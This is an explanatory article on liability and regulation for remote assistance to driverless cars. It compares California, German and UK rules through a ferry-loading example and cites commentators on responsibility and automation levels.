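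Koopman objects that an agent without a steering wheel can still cause harm. He cites a crash in San Francisco in which a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then, without waiting for remote staff, pulled over with the person trapped underneath. Koopman asks what people would think if the car had waited and an operator had told it to pull over, ignoring signs that it was dragging somebody; few would consider that operator blameless.

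A reader replied to Koopman that a properly approved car should see a pedestrian in front of it and brake, whatever a remote operator advised. This is a fair answer to Koopman's related example of an agent who mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. It doesn't cover the moped rider or the children at the bus, whose safety depended on the car obeying a signal.

The companies and Koopman are partly answering different questions. The ADS did all the driving past the bus, but the agent's answer contributed to what it did, so knowing who was driving doesn't settle who should be responsible for the result.

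Koopman would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever its system is engaged, even when the system accepts bad advice. If the system cannot cope, it should hand over completely to a qualified human driver. He warns against blaming mainly the assistants, because a company could then use a poorly paid employee to take the blame for a fault in its system. In his later slides, he allows that assistants and their employers should be accountable where a human operator would be, but only as far as they avoidably contributed to the harm.

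If a car runs over a deckhand's foot during ferry loading, holding the manufacturer responsible would let the deckhand make a claim against one company without first proving whether the agent, the video or the software was at fault. The company has the logs and could work that out afterwards. It would presumably still argue that the deckhand gave an unclear signal, so the ferry operator should keep its own video of the ramp.

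### Whether a car that waits in a lane is Level 4

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, also questions the companies' description. He considers a car Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for remote assistance, or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in an active traffic lane in a way a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. A car that blocks a lane until a remote assistant responds depends on a person much as a Level 3 car does.

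The companies can reply that a car that stops in its path without help already meets SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition. Smith has pushed for four years to change this by setting a minimum standard for what counts as one.

His test depends on what a human driver would do. At the foot of a ferry ramp, a person who didn't understand the deckhand would also stop, and perhaps lower the window to ask. A ten-second pause there is ordinary driving, but a ten-minute wait isn't, because a human driver would have asked somebody or moved aside by then.

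The label could have legal consequences. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the "fallback-ready user", the person who responds to a Level 3 car's request to intervene, to be in the driver's seat. If a regulator accepted Smith's argument, a company running empty cars might have to put somebody in the seat or change what the car does while it waits.

### California

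California's current rules date from an overhaul approved on 28 April 2026 and announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They provide for both remote assistants and remote drivers. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department matched both definitions to SAE International's. A manufacturer that supports its deployed vehicles remotely must meet the state's qualification and training requirements for both groups. The rules therefore allow remote driving but do not require a company to offer it.

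A separate state law, AB 1777, covers emergencies. According to the California State Assembly, since 1 July 2026 manufacturers of cars with no human operator inside have had to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice device. *California AB 1777* (Khorrami Martinez, 2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a remote human must answer within 30 seconds and that officials must be able to reach someone who can immobilise, move or direct the car. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* describes the 30-second limit as part of the DMV's regulations.

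The 30-second limit covers only answering the call, so the car may still be stuck after the company has met it. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024) summarises an early version of the bill, which would have required the remote operator to be able to disable the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directed. A company could therefore have left the driving to a police officer. Still, a 30-second limit is a large improvement on what happened during the blackout, when a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on one call to Waymo.

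Officials can also send a "geofencing" message, which marks an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. According to Khorrami Martinez, the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to do so. A car stuck inside the area may take longer to get out, or need somebody to move it.

The officials Khorrami Martinez lists include police officers, firefighters, paramedics and dispatchers, but not deckhands. Ferry workers might therefore have to call the police before anyone could rely on the 30-second limit. A ferry operator that wanted the same service for an ordinary delay would have to negotiate it with each company.

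Two other requirements would help at a ferry. A manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive autonomously outside their operational design domain, so a car whose domain ends at the tollbooth should not try to board by itself. The manufacturer must also report how often its driverless cars became immobilised in the year before it applied to deploy them. The definition of manual intervention covers a person who drives the car away and, for a car without controls, a remote driver. If the state published these reports broken down by type of place, a ferry operator could see how often a company's cars needed moving.

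The new rules also let police cite driverless cars for moving violations. Koopman told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, but that a public count of violations might change its behaviour.

### Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor doesn't have to drive the vehicle or watch it constantly.

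Under the Act, a vehicle that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the information needed to judge it. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. If a deckhand on a ferry waves a car across a painted line, the supervisor can approve the exception, and the car still checks for people in its path.

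This procedure would also have a supervisor decide whether the car may pass a bus that appears to be signalling, rather than say whether the signals are active, as the agent in Austin had to. That question makes the risk of a careless answer easier to see, but the supervisor could still get it wrong.

The Act sets no limit in seconds for the supervisor's response. The supervisor must assess a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle signals the need for one, and must contact the passengers without delay if the vehicle has entered a minimal risk condition. The vehicle must also enter that condition if it loses its radio connection. A car that lost its connection on a closed ferry deck would therefore stay in place when the crew wanted it to leave.

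Remote driving has its own regulation, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung*, which came into force on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It allows a person at a control station to drive an approved vehicle in an approved area, and the law treats that person as the driver. A company could therefore seek permission for remote driving at a particular terminal, but the regulation does not require anyone to rescue a stuck car remotely.

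### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licence for companies that operate vehicles without a responsible person on board. These companies will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The Act leaves the details to regulations and sets no time limit for a person to answer or move the car.

Under the Act, a vehicle is not travelling autonomously if somebody monitors it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. It can still be travelling autonomously if an agent waits for requests. The Act does not create a general licence for remote driving. In 2023 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, recommended a ban on driving vehicles remotely from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against those drivers. Koopman raises the same objection,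 though the recommendation concerned remote drivers, not assistants.

In June 2025 the government announced plans to allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Companies can therefore plan for the operator's duties, but ferry companies do not yet have a national response time to refer to.

| | California | Germany | United Kingdom |
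|---|---|---|---|
| Must a human be reachable? | Yes, for emergency officials | Yes, the technical supervisor | The licensed operator must be able to respond to problems |
| May a human drive remotely? | The rules provide for remote drivers | Yes, with approval for the vehicle and area | No general licence under the 2024 Act |
| Must a human move a stuck car? | Officials must reach someone who can immobilise, move or direct it | The supervisor must assess manoeuvres but need not drive | The Act leaves this to regulations |
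| How fast? | 30 seconds to answer, 2 minutes to direct cars out of an area | As soon as the vehicle signals, with no figure in seconds | No figure in the Act |

### Whether these laws reach the ferry

California's permit rules for testing and deployment apply to public roads, according to California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A draft of the rules, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), included off-street public parking facilities in its definition of "public road". A publicly owned holding area might count under such a definition, but a ship's deck probably would not. The early version of AB 1777 also limited the emergency phone line requirement to the hours when a car is on a public road.

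Germany's rules for driverless vehicles apply to public road space. German courts can treat private land as public for traffic purposes if the owner lets the general public use it, so a holding area open to anyone with a ticket might qualify. British traffic law often covers "a road or other public place", and the 2024 Act uses the same phrase for the offence of using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. A terminal could count as a public place during loading. Whether a vehicle deck counts is much less certain in both countries, particularly once the ship has left.

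Other law, including negligence and workplace safety law, still applies where these rules do not. Ferry regulations can also cover some of these situations, but British Columbia's, for example, assume that a driver is present to receive the employees' directions.

A ferry operator can set the missing rules in its conditions of carriage. It could require each company to answer deckhands within 30 seconds, to give the crew a way to release the car without a connection, and to accept responsibility for its agents' advice. It could refuse to board cars from companies that do not agree.
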